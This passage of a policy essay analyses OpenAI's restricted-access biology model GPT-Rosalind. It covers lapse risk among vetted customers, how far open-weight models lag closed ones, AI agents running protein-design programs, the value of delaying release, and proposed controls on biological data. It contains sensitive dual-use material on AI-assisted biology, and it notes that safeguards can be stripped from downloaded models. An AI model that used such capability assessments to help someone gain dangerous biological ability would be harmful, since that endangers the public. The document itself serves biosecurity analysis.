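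A serious lapse becomes more likely as the number of customers grows. Suppose that each approved organization has a 1% chance per year of a serious lapse of any kind, a figure invented for illustration. With 20 organizations, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 200, it is about 87%. Most lapses would involve a curious employee or an ordinary thief who was not planning an attack. But OpenAI has widened access several times since April, so it should plan for lapses and judge itself partly on how fast it finds them.

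### TIME's forecast about open-weight models

Vetting can't restrict access to other developers' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In a TIME article that Jaano Junction republished in April, Nikita Ostrovsky cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these models had historically trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months. He inferred that a model as capable as GPT-Rosalind or Mythos could be publicly available by the end of 2026.

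The forecast period, three to seven months after GPT-Rosalind's launch, is mid-July to mid-November, so there has been time for the forecast to come true. Newer estimates of the lag mostly fall within the same range but vary with what the researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, includes several. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking, as does a UK AI Security Institute analysis summarized in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

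| What was measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | About 4 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, August 2026 | 4 to 7 | Semafor |
| Spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

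*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that by 17 June the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on a general index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. So two months after OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, anyone could download a model about as good overall as GPT-5.4, which had nearly tied with GPT-Rosalind on BixBench. GLM-5.2 may not have been as good at biology, though, because models with the same average score can have very different strengths.

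There is much less evidence on biology itself, and Epoch AI's collection has no estimate of the lag there. In SecureBio's tests before its release in April, GPT-5.5 scored higher on virology than any other model the group had tested. Open-weight models were therefore behind at the time, but the result doesn't show by how many months. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that the company's own open-weight model, even after training meant to maximize its biological ability, did worse than o3, a closed model rated below High.

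### Why biology may have a different lag

The lag in biology could be longer than the general lag. Open-weight models do relatively badly on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones or because the public questions end up in the training data. Many of the tests that matter most for biological risk are private. If the lag of eight to ten months applies to these tests, an open-weight model would match the April version of GPT-Rosalind between mid-December 2026 and mid-February 2027, and TIME's forecast would be slightly early or about right.

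Restricted access may slow the open developers. Ostrovsky pointed out that some of them have trained their models partly on the outputs of leading closed models. They can't get GPT-Rosalind's outputs unless a customer breaks the rules. Outputs from public models don't fully replace them, because those models refuse some of the advanced biology questions that GPT-Rosalind answers. OpenAI didn't mention this benefit of the restriction at launch. It would be larger if GPT-Rosalind were far ahead of the models whose outputs are easy to get.

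The lag may also be shorter, because a general model doesn't have to be able to design proteins itself if it can run a program that designs them. Many such programs exist, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that about half of the models in its database were for designing proteins or small molecules. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that many developers of these specialized models, unlike the leading AI companies, have not begun to address misuse.

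General models are already good at using these programs. The research institute RAND tested how well seven AI agents could choose and operate biological tools and concluded that they could handle the first steps, according to the biodefense newsletter *Five Things* (2026). RAND thought this could lower the expertise an attacker needs. It had not tested whether the agents could design anything dangerous, but it recommended testing this.

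Anthropic took a harmless task much further. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview written instructions on how to run a protein-design project and let them work on 16 targets for one to two days each. No human made any design decision. The models chose where on each target a new protein should attach, installed open-source design programs and ranked their own designs. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Of the 15 targets with usable measurements, Claude had produced a protein that attached to 14. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) dates the announcement to August, four months after GPT-Rosalind's launch.

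Although both Claude models are closed, the design programs are open. An open-weight model that becomes as good as the Claude models at operating software could therefore gain much of this ability without special training in biology. It would still lack the practical laboratory knowledge in which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 most clearly outperformed GPT-5.5.

TIME's forecast is therefore plausible for data analysis and other work on a computer, but unproven for help in the laboratory. It has little bearing on GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released six months after the model Ostrovsky was writing about. Approved customers can stay several months ahead of open-weight models for as long as OpenAI keeps improving GPT-Rosalind. That lead is useful to defenders, but it doesn't stop attackers from getting more help as open-weight models improve. If the April model was dangerous, an open-weight model that matches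 it is dangerous too, even if OpenAI's customers have a better one by then.

An open-weight model would also be harder to control than a leaked GPT-Rosalind account. Semafor notes that people can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't close the account or read the logs of someone who runs it at home. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

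### What a restricted model still withholds

OpenAI's own general models are also catching up. They produced the protein designs that OpenAI reported in November without a specialized biology program in the design step. The first laboratory experiment tested small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of 322 designs attached, or about 11%, with at least one success for every target. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' shapes, but specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, an open-source program for designing proteins, reported a success rate of 19%, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

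In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) worked. Changing a protein that already works is easier than inventing one, which probably explains much of the difference. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody had yet confirmed the benchmark result in a laboratory.

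These experiments show that a general model can now do work that used to need specialized software, so a company can't keep an ability scarce for long by restricting only its specialized model. They don't show that the public got a new and dangerous ability in November, because RFdiffusion was already free and a protein that attaches to a target is usually a step toward a medicine. OpenAI has also begun testing GPT-6.2 on the research judgment it advertises in GPT-Rosalind. Turner describes one test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support.

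The restrictions on GPT-Rosalind still keep the public from using a model that is more capable and refuses less often than OpenAI's general models. Its advantage in ability was modest in June, when OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5. That advantage has to be measured again whenever OpenAI releases a better general model, and the public can now use GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-Rosalind's greater willingness to answer can last longer, because OpenAI decides what its public models refuse. Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better on human disease and molecular biology, but they refused between 35% and 90% of the questions and scored higher only on those they answered. A slightly weaker model that answered would have been more useful to someone who needed the questions they refused.

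A model that refuses less often is most useful for questions that SecureBio thinks verified researchers, but not the general public, should be able to ask. Trusted access can keep the answers from most of OpenAI's users, even after the public models have all of GPT-Rosalind's knowledge, but not from someone using a sufficiently capable open-weight model without safeguards. It is therefore better for giving scientists answers without giving them to everyone on ChatGPT than for keeping the underlying ability scarce.

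### Whether a temporary delay is worth having

Supporters of restricted access can accept all this and still argue that a delay of even a few months helps. OpenAI's spokesperson expected that "cyber capabilities are going to diffuse", and argued to TIME for helping defenders early. The argument for biology is similar, but the benefit depends on what people do with the extra time.

Delaying a release can prevent some deaths even without new defenses. In the earlier invented example, a public release of the permissive model would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A six-month delay would prevent 500 deaths on average, simply because the danger would start later. If defenders also used the six months to reduce the risk by a tenth, they would prevent another 100 deaths in each following year. This second benefit counts only if they wouldn't have made the same progress without the delay.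 If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after four months, the last two months of the restriction would add very little.

The benefit also has to be weighed against the research that scientists couldn't do in the meantime. Trusted access reduces that loss by letting some of them use the model, so it is much easier to defend than a delay for everyone.

In biology, developers of most defenses would have little time. OpenAI opened its biodefense program six weeks after the launch. If an open-weight model matched the April GPT-Rosalind after four months, developers would have at most about 11 weeks with the model before attackers could have something similar. If it took seven months, they would have about 24 weeks. Either period might be enough to improve forecasting software, or for government partners to review which threats to prepare for, a use OpenAI lists for them, but not to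 test a vaccine properly.

This period also leaves little time to research the risk. By the time Active Site published its laboratory trial with beginners, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. A similar trial of GPT-Rosalind would have to begin soon after a release to help anyone decide whether to lift the restriction.

Delay is most valuable before an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's parameters. A public release of GPT-Rosalind on OpenAI's own servers would be partly reversible. The company could withdraw the model if it found signs of misuse, but it couldn't take back answers the model had already given.

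### Restricting the most dangerous data

Another approach is to limit what models can learn. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposed sorting biological datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. The levels are modeled on laboratory safety levels, which set stricter rules for more dangerous organisms. Data that could do more to help a model gain a dangerous ability would be placed at a higher level, where scientists would face more controls on access.

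The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. After the anniversary meeting, more than 100 researchers backed controls on data, mainly because a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a related paper that describes the five levels, says the two are "intimately tied". If developers can't get the data that teaches a model to predict a virus's most dangerous properties, their models will probably be worse at predicting them.

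Data controls have an advantage over vetting the users of a finished model. Someone who steals a login or strips the safeguards from a downloaded model still doesn't get an ability that the model never learned. These controls could therefore work on open-weight models, which OpenAI's vetting can't cover.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want to leave most science unrestricted. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they would protect only a narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse, and compares this to how researchers handle sensitive health records. Scientists can study patients' records that aren't on the open internet, so controlling access to pathogen data need not end pathogen research.

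The most obvious objection to controls on data is that they could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers started work within days. Even a two-week approval process would have led to more deaths. The effect may depend on which data the rules cover, because a virus's genome is less revealing than experiments that link changes in the genome to how the virus behaves. But scientists tracking new variants wanted those experimental results quickly too. Rules that allowed rapid release in an emergency would help if somebody had already decided who could declare one.

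Controls would also come too late for data that is already public, since nobody can recall the copies. They would work best on new experiments, and only if scientists and funders in many countries followed them. Reviewers would have to decide which researchers are legitimate, the same problem Steph Batalis raised about restricted models. The US government is also pushing for more data to train AI. Axios notes that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to build AI systems on huge scientific datasets, though such a program could adopt the levels for the small share of data that needs them.

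The proposed data controls would probably have little effect on GPT-Rosalind. In a Lawfare conversation about the proposal, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) distinguish general-purpose models from models trained directly on biological data, such as genetic sequences. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 began as a general model, and much of such a model's information about viruses presumably comes from papers and textbooks, which the proposal would leave open. The controls would do more to limit specialized programs that predict the properties of pathogens, including those that a general model might otherwise learn to run.
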